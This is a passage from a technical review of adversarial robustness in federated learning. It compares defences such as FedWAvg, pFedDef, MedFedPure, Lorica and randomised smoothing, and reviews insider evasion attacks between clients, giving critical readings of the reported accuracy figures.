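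On CIFAR-10 with a very uneven split, EFAT raised clean accuracy from 72.93% to 75.57% and accuracy under transferred PGD attacks from 61.29% to 71.66%. These older results are weak evidence about uneven data. Unlike in the other studies, plain adversarial training did about equally well with IID and extremely non-IID data, so there was little lost accuracy for EFAT to recover. Luo and colleagues also did not test white-box attacks.

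### Reweighting clients by their last layer

The 2026 version of the study by Aldahdooh and colleagues returns to the idea behind SFAT, but uses a different signal. Their rule, FedWAvg, compares the last layer of each client's model with that of the global model:

wₖ = exp(q · cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(q · cⱼ)

Here wₖ is client k's weight in the average and cₖ is the cosine of the angle between the two layers, which is 1 when they point the same way. The setting q controls how strongly the server favours similar clients. If two clients have cosines of 0.99 and 0.90, the first gets about 1.1 times the weight of the second when q = 1, and about 2.5 times when q = 10. The rule needs no extra communication, because clients already send their last layer.

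Aldahdooh and colleagues prove that FedWAvg never increases the weighted average drift of the last layer compared with equal weights. This follows almost directly from giving less weight to clients that have drifted further, and they acknowledge that it does not guarantee better robustness. They tested robustness on 12 transformer variants. With two classes per client, FedWAvg with q = 10 had higher robust accuracy than FedAvg on ten of the variants, but with four classes per client, it did so on only three. Robust accuracy was still low in the two-class setting, where no variant exceeded 14.1%.

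In the same tests, standard methods for uneven data did worse than FedAvg. With four classes per client, the small transformer reached 29.62% robust accuracy with FedAvg, but only 20–22% with FedProx, FedGate and SCAFFOLD, three algorithms designed to reduce drift. SCAFFOLD also doubles the data sent in each round. With IID data, FedGate and SCAFFOLD were about as good as FedAvg.

These results seem to conflict with those of Shah and colleagues, who found that the FedCurv penalty usually improved robustness. But their clients trained convolutional networks for 20 or 50 epochs per round in the CIFAR-10 comparison. Aldahdooh and colleagues used pretrained transformers and a single local epoch, which leaves less drift to correct, and they used a FedProx penalty strength that other researchers had tuned for ordinary training. A company that plans to use adversarial training should therefore test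 such algorithms on robust accuracy, because those that improve clean accuracy may not improve robustness.

### Accuracy gained and lost

The table gives changes in percentage points with non-IID data. A minus sign means that accuracy fell.

| Method and source | Year | Data and model | Attack and L∞ limit | Compared with | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, Shah and colleagues | 2021 (historical) | CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | PGD, 10 steps, 8/255 | No defence | −11.5 | +36 |
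| Plain adversarial training, Shah and colleagues | 2021 (historical) | EMNIST, small network | PGD, 10 steps, 0.3 | No defence | +1.5 | +58 |
| Plain adversarial training, Xiong and colleagues | 2026 | CIFAR-10, VGG11 | Transferred VMIFGSM, 8/255 | No defence | −0.9 | At least +46.5 |
| FedDynAT, 50 rounds, Shah and colleagues | 2021 (historical) | CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | PGD, 10 steps, 8/255 | Plain adversarial training | −0.5 | +7.5 |
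| FedDynAT, 100 rounds, Shah and colleagues | 2021 (historical) | CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | PGD, 10 steps, 8/255 | Plain adversarial training | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| EFAT, Luo and colleagues | 2021 (historical) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Transferred PGD, 10 steps, 8/255 or 16/255 | Plain adversarial training | +2.6 | +10.4 |
| Sharing 10% of the pool, Dang and colleagues | 2025 | CIFAR-10, modified ResNet-18, 5 clients | FGSM, 8/255, with added noise | No sharing | +35.7 | +26.4 |
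| Sharing 50% of the pool, Dang and colleagues | 2025 | CIFAR-10, modified ResNet-18, 10 clients | FGSM, 8/255, with added noise | No sharing | +27.2 | +10.0 |
| Data sharing, Dang and colleagues | 2025 | CIFAR-10, 5 clients | FGSM, 8/255 | CalFAT | +3.8 | +15.2 |
| FedWAvg, q = 10, Aldahdooh and colleagues | 2026 | CIFAR-10, small transformer, 2 classes per client | PGD, 7 steps, 8/255 | FedAvg with adversarial training | −0.3 | +3.2 |
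| FedWAvg, q = 10, Aldahdooh and colleagues | 2026 | CIFAR-10, larger transformer, 2 classes per client | PGD, 7 steps, 8/255 | FedAvg with adversarial training | −4.2 | +8.8 |

What a row measures depends on its entry under "Compared with". The first three rows show the full effect of adversarial training, while most of the others show what a method adds to it. FedDynAT's 7.5 points are therefore in addition to the robustness that plain adversarial training provides.

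The attacks differ as much as the baselines. White-box PGD is the hardest test in the table, and a model that withstands transferred perturbations or a single FGSM step may fail it. In the five-client case, the large gains from data sharing start from a model with only 26.67% clean accuracy, so much of the improvement is in learning to recognise the images at all. The two FedDynAT rows can be compared directly with the first row because all three use the same data split, network and attack.

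## Clients attacking clients, and personalised models as a defence

Most federated adversarial training produces one global model for all clients, so a dishonest client has an exact copy of the model it wants to fool. Personalised federated learning gives each client its own model, built partly from what the clients learn together. Kim and colleagues tested whether personalisation makes clients harder to attack.

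### The internal evasion attack

An internal evasion attack is an evasion attack by one participant on another. For example, one of several companies that train a spam filter together might want its own advertising to get past the others' filters.

1. The company takes part honestly in the training and keeps the finished filter.
2. It runs PGD on its own copy until the copy accepts an altered message.
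3. It sends that message to the other companies' users.

As in the substitute attack, the server sees only honest training. But this attack requires software that lets the client read its model.

The attacker's knowledge of the victim depends on how the clients trained. With FedAvg, the attack is white-box. If every client trains alone, the attacker has only its own unrelated model. Personalised learning is in between, because the models differ but share parts.

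Kim and colleagues split CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 clients, who trained MobileNetV2, a small image network, for 150 rounds. Every client then attacked every other client, using ten PGD steps of size 0.01 and an L2 limit of 4.5, though the pixel scale for these values is unclear. For comparison, an outside attacker computed perturbations on a separate FedAvg model trained from a different random start.

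| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, insiders | Robust accuracy, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| FedEM (personalised) | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| Each client alone | 38% | 33% | 38% |

Sharing more of the model made clients more accurate on ordinary images but also easier to attack. Attacks by other clients lowered the accuracy of clients that trained alone by only five percentage points, but these clients' classifiers were wrong 62% of the time.

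Personalisation may reduce accuracy less than it appears to here. FedEM is meant to do better than a single global model on uneven data, yet it was 17 points less accurate than FedAvg. The two used different learning rates, and a better-tuned FedEM might have been closer in accuracy.

The scoring also makes personalised models look easier to fool than they are. Kim and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the victim's own data but robust accuracy on altered images from the attacker's data. A client that rarely sees horses may misclassify the attacker's horses even without a perturbation. Accuracy on the attacker's unaltered images would separate these errors from those caused by the perturbation, but Kim and colleagues do not report it.

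### When training alone is better on both counts

Kim and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and on Fake News, a set of articles that the model labels real or fake. The CelebA task had 16 classes, one for each combination of smiling or not, male or female, with or without glasses, and with or without a hat.

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, insiders | Robust accuracy, outsider |
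|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | FedAvg | 78% | 0% | 13% |
| CelebA | FedEM | 81% | 13% | 26% |
| CelebA | Each client alone | 61% | 37% | 34% |
| Fake News | FedAvg | 61% | 0% | 25% |
| Fake News | FedEM | 76% | 26% | 48% |
| Fake News | Each client alone | 79% | 23% | 48% |

On Fake News, clients that trained alone had higher clean and robust accuracy than those that used FedAvg, probably because their articles differed too much for one model to suit everyone. FedAvg's accuracy had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points across clients. A client whose articles are nearly all real can also score well alone by almost always predicting "real". If it uses a global model instead, it gains little accuracy, and the other participants have a copy of the model it relies on.

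On CelebA, FedEM was slightly more accurate than FedAvg as well as more robust, so personalisation had no accuracy cost there.

### How FedEM mixes shared models

FedEM, which Marfoq and colleagues introduced in 2021, assumes that every client's data come from the same few underlying distributions in different proportions. In a photo app, these might be pets, vehicles and food. The clients jointly train one model for each distribution, and client c combines their outputs:

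h_c(x) = Σ_m π_{c,m} · h_m(x)

Here h_m is the shared model for distribution m, and π_{c,m} is the share of client c's data that comes from that distribution. Nobody knows these shares in advance, so each client estimates them with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps.

In the first step, the client estimates which distribution each of its images came from. Suppose its current shares of the three distributions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the three models assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 to an image's correct label. Multiplying each share by the matching probability gives 0.10, 0.27 and 0.02. Dividing each product by their total, 0.39, gives a 26% chance that the image came from the first distribution, 69% from the second and 5% from the third.

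In the second step, the client averages these chances over all its images to get new shares. It also trains the three models, and this image counts most towards the second one. The server then averages the clients' versions of each model and sends all three back. With three models, each client has roughly three times as much to train, store and send.

The CIFAR-10 experiment suited FedEM unusually well. Kim and colleagues assigned the ten classes to three underlying distributions, divided each distribution among the clients, and set FedEM to model exactly three distributions. Real data may not divide so neatly. CelebA is the better test because its data is divided among clients more realistically.

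### pFedDef step by step

Kim and colleagues combined FedEM with adversarial training and called the result pFedDef. It lets clients with spare computing power do more of the adversarial training:

1. The system sets a target G for the share of training images that clients should attack, such as 50%.
2. Each client c reports R_c, the largest share it can afford to attack.
3. Each client's share F_c starts at G, or at R_c if that is lower.
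4. The algorithm picks a client with spare capacity at random and raises its share in small steps, as long as this brings the whole system closer to the target. It then repeats this with other clients.
5. Every few rounds, each client runs PGD on its chosen share of images, using its current personalised model.
6. Clients train with FedEM on the mixture of altered and unaltered images.

Step 4, which Kim and colleagues call robustness propagation, tries to reach the target separately for each underlying distribution. Corrected for an apparent slip in the printed formula, it minimises

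Σ_m | Σ_c (F_c − G) · n_c · π_{c,m} |

where n_c is the number of images client c holds. In this example, three clients have 1,000 images each, there are two distributions, the target is 50%, and shares rise in steps of ten points.

| Client | Data from distributions 1 and 2 | Most it can attack | Starting share | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% and 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 80% and 20% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
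| C | 20% and 80% | 70% | 50% | 60% |

The target is 900 attacked images from distribution 1 and 600 from distribution 2. The starting shares give 500 of each, 400 too few from the first and 100 too few from the second. Client B has the same kind of data as A, so its share rises to its limit. Client C's share stops at 60%, because more of its images would overshoot the second target by more than they would help with the first. The system ends with 680 images from distribution 1 and 620 from distribution 2.

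Kim and colleagues gave some clients enough capacity to attack 70% of their images and the rest none. Propagation raised robust accuracy most when few clients had spare capacity, and hardly affected clean accuracy. However, whoever runs the propagation needs to know every client's shares π, which reveal something about the client's data.

Attacking more than 30% of the images, or using more than five PGD steps, added little robustness. If clients attack their images again in every pass, using 30% of the images and five steps takes about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary training, compared with six times for half the images and ten steps. These figures don't include the extra computing needed to train three models.

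### What pFedDef gained

Each cell gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy against insiders and robust accuracy against an outsider, in percent. The CIFAR-100 test had 50 clients.

| Data | FedAvg with adversarial training | Each client alone, with adversarial training | pFedDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 / 30 / 77 | 30 / 28 / 28 | 66 / 48 / 62 |
| CelebA | 78 / 18 / 69 | 58 / 35 / 37 | 78 / 35 / 61 |
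| Fake News | 61 / 0 / 61 | 79 / 48 / 40 | 79 / 52 / 53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 37 / 7 / 31 | 26 / 7 / 9 | 35 / 16 / 29 |

The study's main result is that pFedDef increased robustness against insiders by at least 60% in relative terms. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against insiders rose 18 percentage points, from 30% to 48%, but pFedDef was 14 points less accurate on unaltered images and 15 points less robust against an outsider. On CIFAR-100, the relative gain was about 130%, but robust accuracy reached only 16%.

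The strongest evidence for pFedDef comes from CelebA, where robust accuracy against insiders nearly doubled with no loss of clean accuracy, though robust accuracy against an outsider fell by eight points. The gain on Fake News, from 0% to 52%, is large, but random guessing between two labels would score about 50%.

A simpler defence is for each client to train the global model further on its own data after ordinary federated adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this made the clients' models less alike and raised their robust accuracy against insiders to about the level of pFedDef, though clean accuracy eventually fell as the models overfitted. This local tuning needs one model per client, while pFedDef needs three, so it is a sensible first choice for a company.

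The benefit of pFedDef also depends on how the data are divided. When Kim and colleagues made the split more even, pFedDef became more robust but less accurate, while FedAvg with adversarial training became more accurate but less robust.

### Colluding clients

Several dishonest clients can collude by combining their models. Kim and colleagues tested up to three colluders, each with data from a different underlying distribution. Each colluder computed a perturbation for the same image, and the attack used the average of these perturbations. Adding colluders made attacks on FedEM more successful but made little difference against pFedDef. Kim and colleagues conclude that pFedDef would also withstand attackers who try different mixtures of the shared models.

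Averaging finished perturbations is a weak test of this, because they can partly cancel out. Collusion may not be necessary either. The server sends all three shared models to every client, so after the last averaging step an attacker lacks only the victim's shares π, which are three numbers that add up to 1. A single client could run PGD on all three models at once. If all three give the resulting image the same wrong label, every mixture of them does too. Kim and colleagues did not test this attack, so pFedDef's 48% on CIFAR-10 may overstate its robustness against a client that uses it.

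### Measuring how different two models are

To explain why attacks transfer less between personalised models, Kim and colleagues measured how much the clients' models differed. Their first measure compares decision boundaries. Take an image x that both models classify correctly and a direction d of length 1. The distance from x to the boundary of model h is

N_d(h, x) = the smallest ε > 0 for which h(x + εd) ≠ h(x)

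and the inter-boundary distance between models h and h′ is

I_d(h, h′, x) = | N_d(h, x) − N_d(h′, x) |

Suppose the attacker's model changes its prediction once an image has been moved a distance of 3 in some direction, and the victim's does so at 10. The inter-boundary distance is the difference, 7, and a perturbation of length 5 in that direction fools only the attacker's model. Kim and colleagues measured the inter-boundary distance towards an adversarial image and towards the nearest real image with a different label.

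Their second measure, gradient alignment, compares the two models' loss gradients with respect to the image. PGD follows the gradient of the attacker's model, so the attack should transfer best if the victim's gradient points the same way. Lower values mean better alignment.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Distance towards a real image | Distance towards an adversarial image | Gradient alignment | Robust accuracy, insiders |
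|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| FedEM | 6.8 | 4.5 | 0.78 | 13% |
| Each client alone | 24.2 | 24.0 | 1.31 | 33% |
| FedAvg, adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| pFedDef | 8.8 | 32.7 | 0.85 | 48% |
| Each client alone, adversarial training | 26.6 | 33.3 | 1.29 | 28% |

Among the three undefended methods, the more the clients' models differed by either measure, the harder they were to attack. This pattern did not hold for the adversarially trained methods. Clients that trained alone had very different models but the lowest robust accuracy, because those models were poor classifiers to begin with. Adversarial training also raised FedAvg's robust accuracy from 0% to 30%, although the clients' models stayed identical.

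The distance towards an adversarial image is more than seven times as large with pFedDef as with FedEM. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training makes the clients' models less alike. But gradient alignment hardly changes, so the models seem about as similar in direction with either method.

A simpler explanation is that adversarial training moves every model's boundary further from the image. If two boundaries lie at distances of 4 and 8, the gap between them is 4. Moving both eight times as far away widens the gap to 32, although one is still twice as far away as the other. If so, much of pFedDef's robustness comes from ordinary adversarial training.

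The inter-boundary distance also does not show which model's boundary is nearer to the image. If the victim's boundary is much closer than the attacker's, the distance is large but the attack transfers easily.

### Attacks between hospitals

A dishonest hospital or patient might alter a scan so that an insurer's software finds a tumour and approves a claim. *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023) simulated three hospitals that trained with FedAvg on brain scans and images of lymph-node tissue. Each hospital in turn attacked the others with 100 test images per task.

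| Images | Clean accuracy | Attack success, 20 PGD steps | Attack success, 40 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, meningioma | 84.1% | 27.5% | 33.0% |
| Brain scans, glioma | 61.8% | 51.8% | 63.8% |
| Lymph-node tissue | 77.0% | 61.0% | 82.3% |

Darzi and colleagues tried L∞ limits from 0.01 to 0.10, or about 3/255 to 26/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1. They considered the distortion slight below 0.05. They do not say which limit produced the success rates in the table, so the rates cannot be compared with those in other studies. They also count any change of label as a success, even from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, which matters for a glioma model that is wrong 38% of the time.

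With FedAvg, insiders should be able to fool nearly every client, as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiments. They had less success in the study by Darzi and colleagues, perhaps partly because it used differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to hide what any one patient's data contributed. Each hospital in the study receives a slightly different noisy model. Attacks succeeded less often on the other hospitals' models than on the attacker's own, but Darzi and colleagues do not consider this a reliable defence, and the noise can also lower accuracy.

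An attacker can discard images that fail to fool its own model. Darzi and colleagues report an "error transfer rate" of 75–84% for PGD and 82–91% for FGSM. They don't define the term, but it is probably a form of transfer rate. If so, a hospital that discards its failed images could expect most of the rest to fool other clients' models.

Darzi and colleagues advise hospitals not to insist on identical image processing, because similar data make attacks transfer better. They acknowledge that more varied data may make the shared model less accurate.

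### Newer personalised defences

More recently, Fan and Chen (2026) found in *Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning* that common personalised methods are more vulnerable to transfer attacks than centralised learning, because a malicious client can use its own model to attack its peers. This is compatible with the results of Kim and colleagues, who compared personalised models with FedAvg. Personalised models are safer than FedAvg, which gives every client the same model, but riskier than centralised learning, which gives clients no model. Fan and Chen propose a defence that combines random noise on the inputs with regularisation.

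In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, attacks on undefended clients almost always succeeded, which also suggests that small differences between models are not enough to defend against them.

In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), four clients shared most of a network and kept only the last layers private. During training, one client planted a backdoor, which then worked about as often on honest clients (63%) as on the attacker (62%). The private layers gave no protection because the backdoor was in the shared part. An evasion attack, which takes place after training, could exploit shared features in the same way.

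*MedFedPure* (Karami, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) tested pFedDef against an attacker who knows the model's weights. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 14.28% with an L∞ limit of 0.015 (about 4/255). This limit appears to be smaller than the one Kim and colleagues used, whichever pixel scale they had. The low accuracy suggests that pFedDef relies heavily on the attacker not knowing the victim's exact model, though Karami and colleagues also used a different network and only ten clients.

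One proposed defence adds two steps before a personalised mixture of models classifies an image. First, a network trained to fill in hidden patches of ordinary images tries to reconstruct the image, and the images it reconstructs worst count as suspicious. A diffusion model then adds noise to the suspicious images and removes it, which should also remove any adversarial perturbation.

| Data | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L∞ 0.015 |
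|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | pFedDef | 68.64% | 14.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | MedFedPure | 88.11% | 77.98% |
| Brain scans | pFedDef | 98.33% | 49.50% |
| Brain scans | MedFedPure | 97.67% | 87.33% |

These gains are hard to reconcile with the method. Karami and colleagues describe cleaning only the 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 18% of brain scans with the worst reconstructions. If these percentages apply to the attacked images, cleaning could raise accuracy by at most 5 and 18 points, but the reported gains are 64 and 38 points. They may have set the cut-off using unaltered images, which would cause it to catch many more attacked ones. They left adaptive attacks, which would take the detector and the cleaning step into account, for future work.

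A second comparison, under an L2 limit, is even less reliable. MedFedPure's robust accuracy is 69.13% in the text but 51.43% in the table, only three points above pFedDef. All the baseline figures match those of Kim and colleagues, but the stated perturbation limit is 0.1 instead of their 4.5.

Qi and colleagues designed Lorica to make each client's model robust even to an attacker who knows its weights. Clients share the small added matrices they train, but each keeps its own final classification layer. In a test with 15 clients and a fairly even split of CIFAR-10, Lorica reached 60.8% clean accuracy and 57.5% under white-box PGD. FedAvg with TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, reached 50.1% and 43.4%.

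Qi and colleagues claim larger gains, of up to 55.0% in clean accuracy and 35.3% in robustness. These are relative gains over their weakest baseline, which had 39.3% accuracy on clean data and 42.5% under PGD. It is implausible that an attack would raise accuracy, so TRADES is the better comparison. Lorica beat TRADES by 10.7 points in clean accuracy and 14.1 in robust accuracy. Qi and colleagues did not test attacks between clients, but a malicious client who lacks the victim's final layer should do no better than a white-box attacker who has it.

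## Randomised smoothing and what it certifies

Randomised smoothing can prove that a model's answer for a particular image is robust, which a test with PGD cannot do. It classifies many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and returns the class with the most votes. The vote also determines a distance within which no perturbation can change the answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest distance that can be guaranteed from the vote alone.

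### The certified radius

Let f be an ordinary classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + ξ) = c ), where ξ ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise ξ adds an independent random number to every colour value, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose f assigns noisy copies of x to the top class with probability at least p_A, and to any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer for x + δ whenever ‖δ‖₂ is below

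R = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 in 90% of cases. Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, the radii are as follows.

| Top-class probability | Certified L2 radius | L∞ limit it covers on a 32×32 colour image |
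|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.3/255 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.5/255 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 2.7/255 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 3.6/255 |

The proof looks for the model that a given perturbation δ would harm most. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it, and δ shifts the whole cloud. Among all models that give the top class a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses most from the shift has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. Its share falls to

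Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.1 lowers this share to 81%, and one of length 0.2 lowers it to 68.5%. At 0.32 the share reaches 50%, and the top class can lose its majority.

The argument does not depend on how the attacker found δ, so the certificate holds against SimBA and M-SimBA, perturbations from a substitute model, and a client that runs PGD on the exact weights. The argument also assumes nothing about f, so gradient masking cannot produce a false certificate. The certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same but not that it is correct, so a poisoned model could have a large certified radius around an input it misclassifies.

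An operator can use the certificate without the original image. If the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker changed it by less than that, the original would have received the same label.

### Comparison with common budgets

Randomised smoothing can certify CIFAR-10 images at RobustBench's L2 limit of 0.5. At σ = 0.25, this requires a top-class probability of about 97.7%. The more common L∞ limit of 8/255 is much harder to cover because it allows an L2 change of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. Certifying a radius of 1.74 requires a probability of about 96% even at σ = 1, where the noise is so strong that many images become unrecognisable.

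A computer also has to estimate the probability from a finite number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to calculate a lower limit on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit is about 99.993%, so the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25, well below 1.74.

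At σ = 0.25, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.37 with 100 noisy copies and 0.62 with 1,000. Going from 100 to 100,000 copies takes a thousand times as much computing but increases that radius by a factor of only about 2.5.

Kumar and colleagues used smoothing as a baseline against M-SimBA but do not publish the L2 threshold µ, so readers cannot tell whether their perturbations fell inside a certified radius.

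### Accuracy lost to noise

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues measured it on the full CIFAR-10 test set with a centrally trained 110-layer network.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
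| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognise. To get certificates at a radius of 1.5, an operator has to accept a model that misclassifies more than half of unaltered images, and only 14% of images can be certified at that radius.

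Robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, and accuracy under an attack, which is an upper bound, and the gap between them can be wide. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. However, the paper measured robustness only on inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, which widens the gap. It also used attacks transferred from another model, and a direct attack might have narrowed the gap.

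### Why the model must train on noise

Smoothing works with any classifier, so it can be added to a finished federated model. The certificates would be valid, but few inputs would receive one. At σ = 0.25, the noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 14, more than 40 times the certified radius at a top-class probability of 0.9. An ordinary model is not trained on such noisy images and often misclassifies them. If its predictions are split among several classes with no clear majority, the certified radius is zero.

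Cohen and colleagues therefore add noise to the training images as well. Certified accuracy fell when the training noise differed from the test noise, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

Adversarial training is no substitute for training with noise, because PGD trains a model to resist small, carefully chosen changes, while smoothing requires it to recognise images under large random ones. *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Goldhahn and colleagues, 2021) reports federated experiments in which adversarial training without noise gave poor certificates, hardly better than those from ordinary training.

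### The cost of each prediction

Predicting a label takes far fewer noisy copies than certifying a radius. The smoothed model abstains if the vote is too close to identify the winner reliably. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet with σ = 0.25.

| Noisy copies per image | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

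A prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds on a graphics card, and one with 10,000 took 15 seconds. Certifying a radius took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. At that speed, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 42 hours on one card. Researchers are still looking for faster methods, for example in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026).

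Smoothing multiplies the computation needed for every prediction, whereas adversarial training adds computation only during training. A phone running the smoothed model would have to classify 100 noisy copies of each photograph, which could matter more to its owner than a slower training round.

An attacker can also try to make the smoothed model abstain, which may be nearly as dangerous as a wrong answer when a car has to read a stop sign. A perturbation just inside the certified radius cannot change the smoothed model's true answer, but it may reduce the top class's share to barely over half, making the vote too close to decide with a limited number of copies. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could force frequent abstentions this way.

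### Large images

On ImageNet, the best smoothed models had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, with clean accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44%. These radii are small for the size of the images. On a 224×224 colour photograph, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers all L∞ changes up to 0.33/255, which is less than one brightness level. RobustBench's L∞ limit of 4/255 allows an L2 change of up to 6.1, more than the maximum radius of 3.81 at σ = 1.

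Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images tolerate more noise. Suppose a model first averages each 2×2 block of pixels into one. Averaging four independent noise values halves the noise's standard deviation, so the large image can tolerate twice as much noise as the small one, and its certified radius doubles.

This argument resolves the objection for a fixed L2 limit but not for an L∞ limit. The largest L2 change possible within an L∞ limit also doubles, so the certificate covers the same L∞ limit as before.

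### Changes outside the radius

A perturbation longer than the certified radius may or may not change the answer. If f has two classes and a flat decision boundary, the radius equals the distance to that boundary, so a slightly longer perturbation in the right direction succeeds. But a model can also be far more robust than its certificate guarantees.

Suppose a classifier takes a single number and answers "dog" in a narrow band around zero and "cat" everywhere else. If 46% of the noisy copies fall in the band when the input is zero, a smaller share does for any other input, so the smoothed model answers "cat" for every input. Yet with σ = 1, the certified radius at zero is only 0.1, because the formula uses just the 54% vote for "cat" and not the shape of the band.

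Many realistic changes fall outside the certified radius. A sticker that changes 100 colour values from 0 to 1 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 10. In the ImageNet tests by Guo and colleagues, SimBA's perturbations had an average L2 norm of 3.98, which exceeds the maximum certified radius of 3.81 at σ = 1. A certificate therefore could not rule out a successful attack with a perturbation of that size, but the tests attacked an undefended model and do not show that SimBA would defeat a smoothed one.

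### Smoothing in federated training

Chen and colleagues adapted SmoothAdv, a method that trains a model on noisy adversarial images, to federated learning. In centralised training, SmoothAdv had raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 from 43% to 58%. In the federated version, a client does the following with each minibatch:

1. Draw two noise patterns for each image.
2. Take two PGD steps against the smoothed version of its local model, within an L2 limit.
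3. Add the noise patterns to the attacked image and train on the results, with the correct label.

The server then combines the models with FedAvg. The experiments used AlexNet, an early image network, on CIFAR-10. Each of the 1,000 clients had 500 images, and 100 clients took part in each of the 150 rounds. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so many clients must have held the same ones, which makes the task easier than with separate data.

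The certified accuracy was slightly below that of a centrally trained model and hardly changed when half of each client's images came from a single class. This is encouraging compared with the large losses in federated adversarial training, but the split was much milder than splits that give each client only two classes. Chen and colleagues published the clean and certified accuracies only as curves.

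They also tried computing the attack without calculating a gradient. The client instead multiplies each noise pattern by the probability of the correct class on that noisy copy and averages the results. This made training two to three times faster, with almost the same certified accuracy.

Two random patterns give very little information about the best direction in 3,072 dimensions, so the attack using them must have moved the image almost at random. Since training with it gave the same accuracy as training with the proper gradient, the noise probably provided most of the benefit. The experiments did not include a model trained on noise without attacks, which would have shown whether it did.

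### Local, shared and personalised models

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, tested whether clients get better certificates by training together. They divided CIFAR-10 and MNIST evenly at random among 4 to 100 clients, who trained ResNet18 for 45 rounds. They used smoothing with pixel noise and smoothing with random rotations or shifts of the image. The latter certifies predictions over a range of angles or shifts, which ordinary smoothing largely misses, but not against arbitrary pixel changes.

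With four clients, each client had enough CIFAR-10 images to train a robust model alone. With 10 or 20 clients, federated averaging improved certified robustness to rotation by more than 20%. The gap between the best and worst clients was also wider when they trained alone. Most of the results appear only as curves, as in Chen and colleagues' study.

Personalisation helped most when the global model had not been trained for robustness. In one experiment, ten clients trained a global model on ordinary images, and each then tuned it briefly on its own noisy, rotated or shifted images. Certified accuracy rose for every type of change. At low noise levels, the tuned models clearly outperformed models that clients had trained alone for robustness, with far less training for robustness. At higher noise levels, the two kinds of model were about equal with ten clients, but the tuned models were better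 with 100. If the global model had already been trained on rotated images, further tuning made little difference.

Alfarra and colleagues also tested models between the two extremes. Each client k minimised

λ · ℓₖ(wₖ) + (1 − λ) · ‖wₖ − w̄‖²

where ℓₖ is the loss on its own data, wₖ its weights and w̄ the average of all clients' weights. At λ = 1, every client trains alone, and lower values keep the models closer together. For rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, λ = 0.1 gave the best certificates, better than those of a single global model. The best value varied for other changes and on MNIST.

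A certificate doesn't depend on differences between clients' models, unlike the protection that Kim and colleagues measured, so a client can stay close to the average model without weakening its certificates. But Alfarra and colleagues tested only evenly divided data, so it is unclear whether the same value of λ would suit clients whose data contain different classes.

### Measuring certified accuracy without a shared test set

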